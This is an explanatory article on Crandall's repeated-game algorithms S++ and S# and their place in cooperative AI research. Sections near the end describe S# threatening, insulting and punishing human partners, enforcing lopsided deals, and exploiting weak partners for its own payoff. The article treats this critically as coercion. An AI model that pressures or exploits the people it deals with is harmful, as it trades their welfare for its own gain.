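# Jacob Crandall's research on repeated games and its place in cooperative AI

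## Repeated games and the problem Crandall set out to solve

Jacob Crandall is a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. He builds algorithms that learn to cooperate with partners, human or machine, whose interests only partly match their own. He began this work in his doctoral dissertation at BYU, *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (2005). He then worked at MIT on how people supervise unmanned vehicles, moved to the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi in 2008 and returned to BYU in 2016. His best-known algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), was published in 2018. It plays games with people over many rounds and exchanges short messages with them as they play.

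The games are mostly small. In a matrix game, each player makes one choice per round without seeing the other's, and a table gives the payoffs. Some games are pure contests, like chess or poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In others, the players want exactly the same thing and only have to coordinate. Crandall works on the wide range of mixed-motive games in between, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

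### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and in the version that Crandall has used since his dissertation the payoffs are these, with the row player's listed first:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

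If the game lasts a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who defects. Both players therefore defect and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing their choice alone.

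In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Defecting every time can therefore be a poor policy, even though it is the best move in any single round. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, worked through 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, a simple strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. He used the payoffs in the table above divided by five. On the table's scale, a player who always cooperates averages 3 points a round, while a player who always defects gets 5 once and then 1 nineteen times, for an average of 1.2.

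This depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both know which round is last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. The threat of later defection then no longer deters defection in the round before, and so on backward. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout gives an expected total of 3/(1 − p), while defecting gives 5 now plus an expected p/(1 − p) later. Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more, which is a modest requirement for a long relationship.

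*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) used online experiments to test whether a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicts people's choices. The threshold predicted choices better when people played against profit-maximizing algorithms. The type of opponent and its strategy also mattered.

### Too many ways to cooperate

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee an average payoff of 1 by always defecting. The folk theorem, a central result on repeated games, holds that any pair of average payoffs the game can produce can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least that guaranteed amount and play is likely enough to continue. Infinitely many arrangements qualify, including mutual cooperation at 3 each and permanent defection at 1 each. Another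 is a lopsided deal in which both players cooperate in odd rounds and only the row player defects in even rounds, which averages 4 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player. The column player still does better under this deal than with the 1 that would follow a breakdown.

One way to single out an outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. Mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, while the lopsided deal scores only (4 − 1) × (1.5 − 1) = 1.5. In Crandall's studies, a round counts as mutual cooperation when both players play the Nash bargaining solution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means both cooperate, while in some other games it means taking turns getting the higher payoff.

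A self-interested player need not settle for the bargaining solution, though, as Crandall showed in his dissertation with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each; if one goes straight, that driver gets 3.5 and the other 2; if neither swerves, both get 1. The bargaining solution has both swerve every time. But if one driver goes straight in every fifth round and the other puts up with it, the first averages 3.1 and the second 2.8. If the other driver won't put up with it, the first may lose more than they gain by trying. The payoff table doesn't show which case applies, so the player has to find out how this particular partner behaves, which is why Crandall saw this as a learning problem.

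People can also sort this out by talking. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that are not binding and do not directly change anyone's payoffs. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a message such as "let's both cooperate" gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, and a player who plans to defect can send it too. Over many rounds, the same message can help players settle on one of the many possible arrangements, and a player who breaks a promise in one round has to deal with the other player's response in the next.

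### What a good algorithm would need

The learning algorithms that Crandall surveyed in 2005 mostly failed even at the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Many relied on reinforcement learning, which estimates from experience how much each action pays. Its mathematics assumes that the environment does not change, which is false when the partner is also learning. In one demonstration in the dissertation, two copies of an algorithm called GIGA-WoLF played the game with the payoffs above and quickly settled into mutual defection, earning 1 point each. Crandall considered this result typical of the algorithms in his survey.

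GIGA-WoLF belongs to a family of algorithms that minimize regret, the gap between what a player earned and what its best available strategy would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. Regret can be misleading because it treats those moves as fixed, even when the partner would have reacted to a different strategy. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for 20 rounds earns 3 points a round but has a regret of 2, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5. A player who always defects has no regret but earns only 1.2 points a round, because tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. Crandall proposed another measure, "disappointment", which compares a player's earnings with what its best strategy would have earned if the partner had reacted to it. An algorithm cannot compute disappointment during play against an unknown partner, so the measure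 serves only for grading algorithms afterwards.

With Michael Goodrich, his doctoral adviser, Crandall had at first asked for something fairly modest. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, wanted a learner never to settle for less than it could guarantee itself alone, and to compromise when compromise pays. By 2018 the list had grown more demanding. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, set three requirements:

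- Generality: the algorithm must do well across a wide variety of games, not in one for which somebody tuned it.
- Flexibility: it must build a working relationship with people and machines without knowing beforehand how they behave. That includes deterring a partner who tries to exploit it and winning over one who distrusts it.
- Learning speed: with people, it must find effective behavior within a few rounds.

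The need for speed ruled out most existing algorithms. Many needed thousands of rounds to learn anything useful in even the simplest games, and experimenters can't expect a person to sit through more than about a hundred. The requirements also conflict, because an algorithm that must cope with any partner has more to learn before it can commit to a strategy.

### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 kinds of game

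To see how well existing methods met these demands, Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms against one another in two-player games where each player has two actions. A taxonomy sometimes called the periodic table of 2×2 games sorts these games by how each player ranks the four possible outcomes. Without ties, each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the row or column labels doesn't change a game's structure, so each structure appears four times among these combinations. That leaves 144 distinct structures, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

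The entrants came from economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. The researchers ranked them on six measures:

- average payoff across all games and partners
- the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any rival
- its worst relative result
- its share of a simulated population in which successful strategies spread over 10,000 generations
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, each counted separately

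They did all this for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, which gives each algorithm 18 ranks. A selection of the results follows.

| Algorithm | Mean of 18 ranks | Best and worst rank | Rank on average payoff at 100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 2, 8 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 1, 20 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 3, 21 | 14 / 20 / 4 |
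| Generalized tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8, 23 | 11 / 14 / 22 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 18.1 | 13, 23 | 14 / 19 / 23 |
| Random play | 24.4 | 23, 25 | 24 / 25 / 25 |

Crandall's 2014 algorithm, S++, switches among a set of ready-made strategies and simple learners as it plays. It never ranked below second on any measure. M-Qubed, the algorithm from his dissertation, learns slowly, so it ranked twentieth on average payoff after 1,000 rounds but fourth after 50,000.

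Two limitations qualify the result slightly. An algorithm's rank depends on which others are in the pool, and the team that built S++ also picked the pool. The simulated populations and tournaments help by varying the mix of opponents, but they draw on the same 25 entrants. The measures also reward earnings, which is not quite the same as rewarding cooperation. Bully came third by pressing for the larger share, and S++ itself exploits weak partners when it can. Still, the lead held across six measures and three game lengths, so it is hard to attribute to a lucky choice of test.

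Generalized tit-for-tat is perhaps the most instructive failure, because the original tit-for-tat is so famous. Crandall and colleagues attribute the poor results of strategies from the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly to their failure to adapt to the partner, which hurts most in long games. The last column of the table fits that explanation. A sensible fixed rule does tolerably well while the learners have little experience, but over 50,000 rounds they discover what each partner will accept or give away, while the fixed rule stays the same.

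The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an unusually convenient game for such a rule. It has one obvious cooperative move, and the way to punish a defector is to defect, which is also the safest move (1 point instead of 0). In the dissertation's version of Chicken, punishing a partner who keeps going straight means going straight too, and getting 1 point instead of the 2 from swerving. Crandall had already listed weaknesses like this in a generalized tit-for-tat designed by Michael Littman and Peter Stone. Where the fair outcome requires taking turns, their method did not specify how the players should coordinate their turns, so in some games they might never cooperate. Its punishments could last so long that a learning partner could no longer tell which action had caused them. And if the partner proposed a different but equally reasonable compromise, the algorithm had no way to accept it.

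### S++ meets people

Success against 24 other programs is weak evidence of how well an algorithm will do with people, so the researchers paired S++ with human players in four repeated matrix games of at least 50 rounds. For comparison, they also used MBRL-1, an older kind of learner that models its partner's behavior and plays the best reply to it. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but Crandall and colleagues report that S++ and a human reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds across the four games. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

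*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) had described in more detail a study with a matching design. Its 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and two games with three actions per player. One of the three-action games was a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which the players do best by taking turns winning. The researchers invented the other, called Chaos, and designed it so that the right action would not be obvious. Participants could not send messages, and they did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, or how long the game would last. They earned between $5 and $15, depending on their scores.

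With human partners, S++ earned about as much overall as people did. Pairs of S++ earned more than pairs of people, who often never found a compromise that would have benefited both. But in Chicken, two copies of S++ began by trying to bully each other and sometimes took more than 50 rounds to stop.

In 2014 the researchers took these results as a sign that machines were catching up with people in social games. That was a fair reading of the payoffs, but matching people was a low standard in games where people themselves did poorly. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, a preprint of the 2018 paper, instead emphasized that cooperation was too rare, although S++ cooperated with people about as often as people did with each other. They suspected that the problem was a lack of cheap talk, since earlier research had found that people cooperate more in repeated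 games when they can exchange messages, and S++ could neither send messages nor use them. Because a study without communication could not test this idea, Crandall's group gave S++ a way to talk and let the people talk too.

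## Crandall's position: simple strategies and clear signals can win people's cooperation

Most learning algorithms would be hard to adapt to communicate with people, because they store what they learn as numbers that mean little to a person. S++ is an exception because it switches among a small set of experts (ready-made strategies and simple learners), most of which follow a policy that anyone could explain in a sentence, such as offering to cooperate and punishing a partner who defects. Crandall and colleagues used this to build S#, which tells its partner what it plans to do and considers the partner's proposals when it picks an expert. When the players can't exchange messages, S# is identical to S++.

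### The deals S# considers

Before the first round, S# uses the payoff table to work out what arrangements the two players could reach. It adds up their payoffs with a weight ω, between 0 and 1, on its own:

weighted payoff = ω × own payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff

It then finds the pair of moves that makes this sum largest, and repeats the calculation for several values of ω. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, when ω = 0.5, mutual cooperation scores 3, a lone defection by either side scores 2.5 and mutual defection scores 1. The best pair is therefore mutual cooperation, with payoffs of (3, 3), where S#'s payoff is listed first. When ω = 0.9, the best pair is S# defecting while its partner cooperates, which scores 4.5 and has payoffs of (5, 0). When ω = 0.1, the best pair has payoffs of (0, 5).

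S# can also alternate between two of these outcomes from one round to the next. Crandall's group left out longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to follow. That makes six possible plans:

| Plan | S#'s average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only S# defects, every round | 5 | 0 |
| Only the partner defects, every round | 0 | 5 |
| Both cooperate, then only S# defects | 4 | 1.5 |
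| Both cooperate, then only the partner defects | 1.5 | 4 |
| The players take turns defecting | 2.5 | 2.5 |

S# keeps five plans. One is the plan closest to an egalitarian outcome, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. Two more are the best plans for each player that still give the other at least what it could guarantee itself alone. That guarantee is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which rules out the 5–0 plans and leaves the two that give one player 4 and the other 1.5. S# picks the last two plans so that the set covers a wide range of outcomes.

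Each plan then produces two experts. One follows its half of the plan whatever the partner does. The other is a trigger strategy, which offers the same plan but punishes a partner who departs from it. Three more experts, including the learner MBRL-1 and a cautious strategy that secures the guaranteed payoff, bring the total to 13. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the set includes a generous form of tit-for-tat, a strategy that always cooperates, and others that resemble Bully.

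A trigger strategy punishes by holding the partner to the lowest payoff it can. It stops once the partner's total, counting from the defection, is less than they would have earned by sticking to the plan. Suppose the plan is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once. They get 5, and S# then defects, so they can get at most 1 a round. After one round of punishment they have 6 points, the same as they would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. After two rounds of punishment they have 7 instead of 9, so the punishment ends.

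Lopsided plans can take much longer to enforce. Under the deal that gives S# a payoff of 4 and its partner 1.5, a partner who defects in a round meant for mutual cooperation loses very little future payoff. By the same rule, S# has to punish them for six rounds before defecting leaves them worse off.

### Choosing a plan

S# decides how much to hold out for by means of its aspiration level, α, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. Once the game starts, it repeats these steps:

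1. It estimates each expert's potential, the highest payoff that expert could be expected to bring, and sets aside any expert whose potential is below α.
2. Among the rest, it keeps those whose plan matches the partner's latest proposal. If none match, it ignores the proposal.
3. It selects one of the remaining experts with a "satisficing" rule, which looks for an option that is good enough and doesn't insist on the best.
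4. It follows that expert for m rounds.
5. It updates the aspiration level by α ← λ^m·α + (1 − λ^m)·R, where R is its average payoff over those m rounds and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old expectations fade.

Crandall and colleagues describe S++ as the same procedure without the second step and without any speech.

In an illustrative case, λ = 0.9, m = 2 and the aspiration level α starts at 4. Mutual cooperation yields only 3, so S# excludes it for now and tries a plan that favors itself. The partner doesn't go along, and both players defect for two rounds, which makes R = 1. The new aspiration level is 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 = 3.43, which is still too high for mutual cooperation. After two more rounds of mutual defection, it falls to 0.81 × 3.43 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.97, and mutual cooperation qualifies for the first time.

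If the partner now cooperates, S# earns 3 a round and its aspiration level rises gradually toward 3 without passing it. S# still doesn't consider the plan of taking turns defecting, which is worth 2.5. Plans worth more than 3 remain available, but a payoff of 3 is already good enough under a satisficing rule, so S# has little reason to look for them. This roughly explains the algorithm's "loyalty".

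In this example, a partner's proposal to cooperate every round has no effect while α is 4 or 3.43, because no acceptable expert matches it. When α is 2.97, the same proposal leads S# to skip the lopsided plans and choose the fair one. Proposals save time by showing which of the acceptable plans the partner also likes, but they never make S# aim below its aspiration level.

### What S# says, and when it stops

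Each expert comes with a small state machine, a diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to another. Every event triggers a particular kind of message. For the trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, a typical sequence runs like this:

- At the start, S# proposes the plan and warns that it will punish a partner who doesn't follow it.
- If the partner follows the plan, S# sends praise.
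- If the partner departs from it, S# sends a complaint. If the partner also profited, it announces a punishment.
- While the punishment lasts, S# gloats.
- Afterwards it sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the plan again.

S# had 19 stock messages, some of them rough in tone. BYU's 2018 news story *Let’s make a deal* gives examples ranging from "Sweet. We are getting rich!" to "Curse you!" and "In your face!" The researchers wrote the messages and decided which events would trigger them, while S# learned which expert to choose. Snow's (2017) news article *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans* gives S# too much credit by saying that the computers learned what the phrases meant as they played.

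These events can occur in any repeated game. S# can always check whether a payoff meets expectations, whether a plan is fair and whether a partner has kept to it, so it can generate messages for games its designers never saw. The messages also match what the algorithm is doing, because a promise comes from the expert that is about to act on it. S# typically carries out the plans it proposes.

A hostile partner can exploit announced plans, so S# goes quiet when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues add that people use silence as a punishment too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner could also propose mutual cooperation every round and then defect, and S# would keep accepting once α was 3 or less. To limit the damage, S# considers a partner's proposals less often the more that partner breaks them.

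### Tests with people

Crandall's group ran three user studies in which 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game, a three-action game in which the players do well by taking turns. The interface hid who or what the partner was. In some conditions, both players sent messages at the start of each round, before either could see the other's. People could only choose from the same stock messages as S#.

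Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair. (BYU's news story reports the doubling for every pairing, but the published paper reports it only for these two.) Since S# without messages is S++, the comparison supports the suspicion that cheap talk was what S++ lacked. Across the study, players' payoffs were also strongly correlated with the proportion of mutual cooperation (0.909).

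Pairs of S# did better still, cooperating about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. According to Snow, cooperation at the end of the games was almost 100% between machines and about 60% between people.

S# sent more hateful and threatening messages than people did, and less praise. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how participants rated S# and human partners for intelligence, clear intentions or useful communication, or in how often they thought each was human. The study had 66 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference but was less likely to miss a large one.

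The group also tried a repeated stochastic game, in which each round is a sequence of moves. S# finds its plans for such games much as before, except that the value of a pair of moves also includes the expected value of the situation that follows. The value of the pair of moves a in situation s is Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′)·V(s′), where y is the weighted payoff from those moves, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the highest Q available there.

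In their Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. The players can get 18 points each in every round, but they average 25 each if they alternate who takes the best set, which earns 40 points and leaves the other player with 10. Spelling out a full plan block by block would be tedious, so the algorithm used phrases such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff" and left the partner to infer the rest.

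S#−, the early version used in this test, could speak but couldn't respond to what people said. Its messages still substantially raised its payoffs with people. Crandall's group also ran it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to play the game face to face. The higher payoffs suggest that vague descriptions of a plan can be enough to win cooperation, at least when the players have many rounds to sort out the details.

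### Plans matter more than manners

Messages might help because they are friendly, because they carry information, or because a partner that talks seems more human. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), a team that included Crandall, tried to separate these explanations in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*. They gave S# four personas named after well-known figures. "Carnegie" followed the advice of Dale Carnegie's self-help book and avoided criticism. After punishing someone, it said "I'm really sorry I had to do that". "Spock" stated facts without emotion, and in the same situation said only "I punished u." "Biff" was rude and boastful. "Thumper" took in the partner's messages but sent none.

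They also gave the four styles to EEE#, an algorithm that chooses experts more leniently. Ninety-six people at the Masdar Institute each played four games of 50 rounds against either S# or EEE#, which used a different style in each game. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the familiar payoffs multiplied by 20.

The silent style had less influence than any other, even Biff's insults, whether the researchers measured the algorithm's payoffs or its partner's cooperation. The algorithm's behavior also mattered. S# defected 76% of the time in the round after a partner exploited it, compared with 27% for EEE#, so people had to cooperate with S# to do well. They earned less with S# than with EEE#, but they rated S# just as highly when it spoke like Carnegie or Spock. They gave it low ratings when it spoke like Biff or Thumper.

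A further study with 48 people at BYU tested versions of the algorithm without the ability to state plans or understand proposals. S# with Carnegie's manners and both abilities beat these stripped versions on every measure. Without the abilities, Carnegie showed no statistically significant advantage over silence. This is probably the best evidence for Crandall's view that the plans matter most, although the study removed speaking and understanding together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Manners still had some effect, since people liked the stripped Carnegie better than the stripped Biff.

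Oudah and colleagues' measure of "influence" counts a partner as cooperating whenever their move gives the algorithm the most it could get from its own move. This differs somewhat from cooperation in the everyday sense, since a person who always gave way to a bully would score perfectly. The study therefore shows that clear plans help an algorithm get people to make moves that benefit it, which may or may not benefit them too.

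### Why two machines did better than two people

Crandall and colleagues trace the gap between pairs of S# and pairs of people to two human habits. After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely stopped cooperating. Many people did, and they almost always earned less as a result. Many participants also broke promises. Crandall told BYU that about half of the people lied at some point, whereas S# was "programmed to not lie" and learned to keep cooperating.

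The researchers estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often, on average, as pairs of S# if everyone had kept their promises and never abandoned an established pattern of cooperation. Crandall made a stronger claim to BYU, saying that two honest and loyal people would have done as well as two machines.

Nobody observed such people, though. The estimate changes the broken promises and defections but holds the rest of the game fixed, which is much the same flaw that Crandall had found in regret. A person who meant to keep every promise might make fewer of them, which would make the estimate too high, and a partner who was treated more honestly might become more trusting, which would make it too low.

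Unlike two strangers, two copies of S# also start with the advantage of computing the same list of plans and attaching the same meaning to every message. Loyalty and honesty may still explain most of the gap, but testing that properly would require changing how people behave and letting the games play out.

### The general case for talking

Crandall draws the broader lesson that a machine can win people's cooperation without a sophisticated theory of how they think. The 2017 preprint stresses that S# doesn't use complex models of its partner. It needs a varied set of simple strategies, a sensible way of choosing among them and the ability to explain itself. The way of choosing matters, since more conventional selection rules with the same strategies built good relationships in far fewer kinds of game. The full title of Crandall's 2020 essay in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *When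 Autonomous Agents Model Other Agents*, also refers to speaking and listening, as "Mouths" and "Ears".

Crandall made the case most plainly to the Utah news outlet KSL, in *Artificial intelligence compromises better than humans, BYU researchers say*. He called talking to people "the key point" in getting them to cooperate, which meant telling them the plan, complaining when they broke it and complimenting them when they did well. Once the machine did this, he said, "something flips in the person" and they think differently about the relationship. The experiments support the claim that people's behavior changes. The claim about their thinking is Crandall's interpretation, although it fits with reports from BYU participants that they understood the machine's intentions better in the version that stated its plans than in the others.

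Crandall also hopes that people can learn from machines. Friendships and marriages break down, and a machine that is good at compromise might teach people to compromise better. None of the S# studies tested this, and Crandall told KSL that a lot of work remained before anyone could use AI that way.

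## What the cooperative AI agenda took from this work, and where it differs

Almost three years after S#, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field around the kind of problem S# addresses. It defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI's web page for the paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field.

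### Too much attention to conflict

Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI researchers have focused too much on games of pure conflict. AI programs have mastered backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where no player has a reason to help an opponent. Such games are also convenient to study. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibrium strategies are equally good, and each guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Players therefore don't face the problem Crandall worked on, which was how to choose among many equilibria with different payoffs.

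Dafoe and colleagues show how unusual pure conflict is with the same taxonomy of 144 games that Crandall used as a test set. For each of one player's 24 possible rankings of the outcomes, exactly one ranking by the other player reverses it completely. So 24 of the 576 combinations, or 6 of the 144 structures, are pure conflict. By the same reasoning, another 6 are pure common interest. The remaining 132 have mixed motives.

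This doesn't show how often people meet each kind of game, since a rare structure could still describe a common situation. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare in real life too, but they offer this as a belief. Their better argument is that pure conflict is rare among three players, because two of them will usually have some reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

They also counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by the kind of game studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough guide, and even 15% is well short of a majority, but the argument requires only that machine learning leaned toward conflict more than those other fields did, and the figures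 support that.

The agenda then lists four things that cooperation requires:

- understanding what others believe, want and can do
- communication, including ways to overcome mistrust
- commitment, meaning the ability to make promises and threats credible
- institutions, from informal norms to legal systems

S# mostly concerns communication, and repeated play provides some commitment. S# contributes less to understanding, since only some of its experts model the partner, and a game between two isolated players has little room for institutions.

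### Two citations

Dafoe and colleagues cite Crandall's 2018 paper twice but never describe S# or report its results. They first cite it when sorting research by who is cooperating, as one of two examples of work on cooperation between people and machines. The other example dates from 1994. Later, in a passage on negotiation, they write that cheap talk can play an important role when players have no formal way to make an agreement, "including in human-machine interactions". They cite Crandall's paper as evidence for the quoted phrase.

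Dafoe and colleagues took one useful finding from Crandall, that cheap talk can work between a person and a machine. His work gets only a passing mention in their agenda, as do most of the hundreds of works it draws on, in fields from evolutionary biology to cryptography. Among earlier computer scientists, Sarit Kraus is more likely to have shaped the agenda's framework. Dafoe and colleagues discuss at some length her 1997 case for studying mixed motives, and they note that the dimensions she used to organize the field recur in their own paper.

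Crandall's work fits more naturally into an agenda published eleven months earlier, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In the part on systems that keep a human in the loop, Clifton calls for more study of how people and AIs actually behave in games with each other, rather than how perfectly rational players would. Crandall's user studies did this on a small scale.

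But Clifton worries most about conditions that those studies left out. Drawing on research into why states go to war, Clifton singles out two causes of conflict: the parties can't credibly commit to a settlement, or they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. S# handles the first through repetition and avoids the second because it plans from payoffs it already knows for both sides.

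Some later papers on related problems do not cite Crandall. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) call equilibrium selection, the problem of getting players to settle on the same good equilibrium, "important and understudied". They warn that each player may follow an equilibrium slightly better for itself, producing a combined result that is neither an equilibrium nor good. Two copies of S++ bullying each other in Chicken are a fair example, but the paper does not cite Crandall. Neither does *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to sustain cooperation among language models. Vincent Conitzer co-wrote both papers, so they are weak evidence about the field at large.

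Conitzer and Oesterheld consider repetition a brittle solution, because some games happen only once (their example is nuclear war) and because cooperation can collapse suddenly when conditions change a little. This is one reason they are more interested in options that people lack, such as programs that read each other's source code and so have less need to tell each other their plans.

### Strategies by design or by training

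Dafoe and colleagues describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning. They therefore want training environments in which an agent can learn to cooperate and must cooperate to succeed. By contrast, S# mainly chooses among experts and messages that Crandall's group designed by hand.

The advantage of designing by hand is clearest in communication. Dafoe and colleagues explain that a message means nothing without common ground, the background knowledge that speaker and listener share. Machines that develop their own signals through training can cooperate with each other, but the resulting languages typically lack basic features of human ones. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before people can communicate with such machines. This problem did not arise with S# because people wrote the sentences it uses.

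This limits what S# can express. Dafoe and colleagues compare scuba divers' hand signals, a small vocabulary in which each sign has one precise meaning, with American Sign Language, which is ambiguous and open-ended but can express far more. The 19 stock messages of S# are much closer to the divers' signals. They suit a game with six possible plans but would work poorly for negotiating a lease. Since 2020, language models have removed much of this trade-off, because they already have a human vocabulary that nobody had to write for the specific task.

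A less visible difference is how success is defined. The agenda's goal is joint welfare, while Crandall and colleagues judge a player by its own total payoff and treat mutual cooperation as "a supporting factor", valuable because it usually goes with high payoffs. The two standards agree when cooperating earns a player the most, but they diverge when a partner is easy to exploit, because S++ then exploits it for a higher payoff.

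### Why talk needs a future

Both groups value cheap talk but recognize that it can't produce cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agenda uses the Stag Hunt to explain why. In this game, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare. If both hunt the stag, they get 1 each. A player who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2, and a player who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. A hunter should therefore hunt the stag only if the other is more than 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, likely to do the same.

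In a Stag Hunt, announcing "stag" can be enough to get both players to hunt stag. If the listener believes the announcement, their best reply is to hunt stag too, which gives the speaker a reason to do as announced. Game theorists call such a message self-committing. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, "I'll cooperate" isn't self-committing, because the speaker earns more by defecting even if the listener believes the message.

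Repetition changes this by turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. Take the payoffs used earlier, with a 90% chance of another round each time, and suppose each player picks one of two policies: defect always, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. The expected totals are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
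|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Always defect | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each policy is now the best reply to itself, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the players have to coordinate on one of them. The message "I'll cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing, because a speaker who is believed gets 30 by keeping the promise and 14 by cheating. It doesn't prove good intentions, since a player who plans to cheat also does better if believed (14 instead of 10). But it gives both players a reason to try the better equilibrium, and repeated play lets each check whether the other is cooperating.

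Dafoe and colleagues note that moving to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than staying in one, because the players have no experience of it and must "jointly imagine or stumble towards" it. This fits well with Crandall and colleagues' finding that messages helped both people and S# reach a pattern of mutual cooperation sooner.

### Threats

S# sent more hate and threats than people did. This relates to one of the main worries in the cooperative AI agenda, that the skills agents use to cooperate can also be used for coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from others through threats or force. For example, an agent that can make a credible promise can usually also make a credible threat.

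They don't conclude that threats are always bad. Punishment often sustains cooperation, and people who sign a contract choose to face a penalty if they break it. They also suggest that cheap talk may favor cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore the channel if listening doesn't benefit it.

That last point gives S#'s partners less protection than it seems to, because a person who ignores the message announcing a punishment is still punished. Suppose S# insists on a lopsided deal worth 4 points to itself and 1.5 to its partner. Giving in is sensible for the partner, and it raises the joint payoff to 5.5 points, from 2 in a breakdown. Fair cooperation would bring 6, however, and the partner bears the whole loss. The deal meets the agenda's definitions of both cooperation and coercion, so which to call it is partly a matter of taste.

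Threats also do harm when a player carries them out, which is why Clifton counts executed threats among the failures of cooperation. In the earlier example, where S# punishes a single defection for two rounds, S# itself gets 2 points instead of 9.

Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out if everybody makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They admit that this works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. The S++ pairs that bullied each other in Chicken are a small counterexample, because their threats cancelled out but they still lost points in the meantime. A person facing a skilled machine can also take little comfort from the argument, because only the machine has improved.

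The persona experiments of Oudah and colleagues narrow the dispute. People preferred the polite S# to the rude one, so it could apparently drop the insults and lose little. But the polite version punished people too, so the experiments don't show whether S# could also drop the punishments. One open question in the agenda is whether researchers can build tests of an AI's disposition to coerce. A test for an agent like S# would have to examine the deals it enforces, because its tone is easy to change and reveals little about that disposition.

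### Telling people that their partner is a machine

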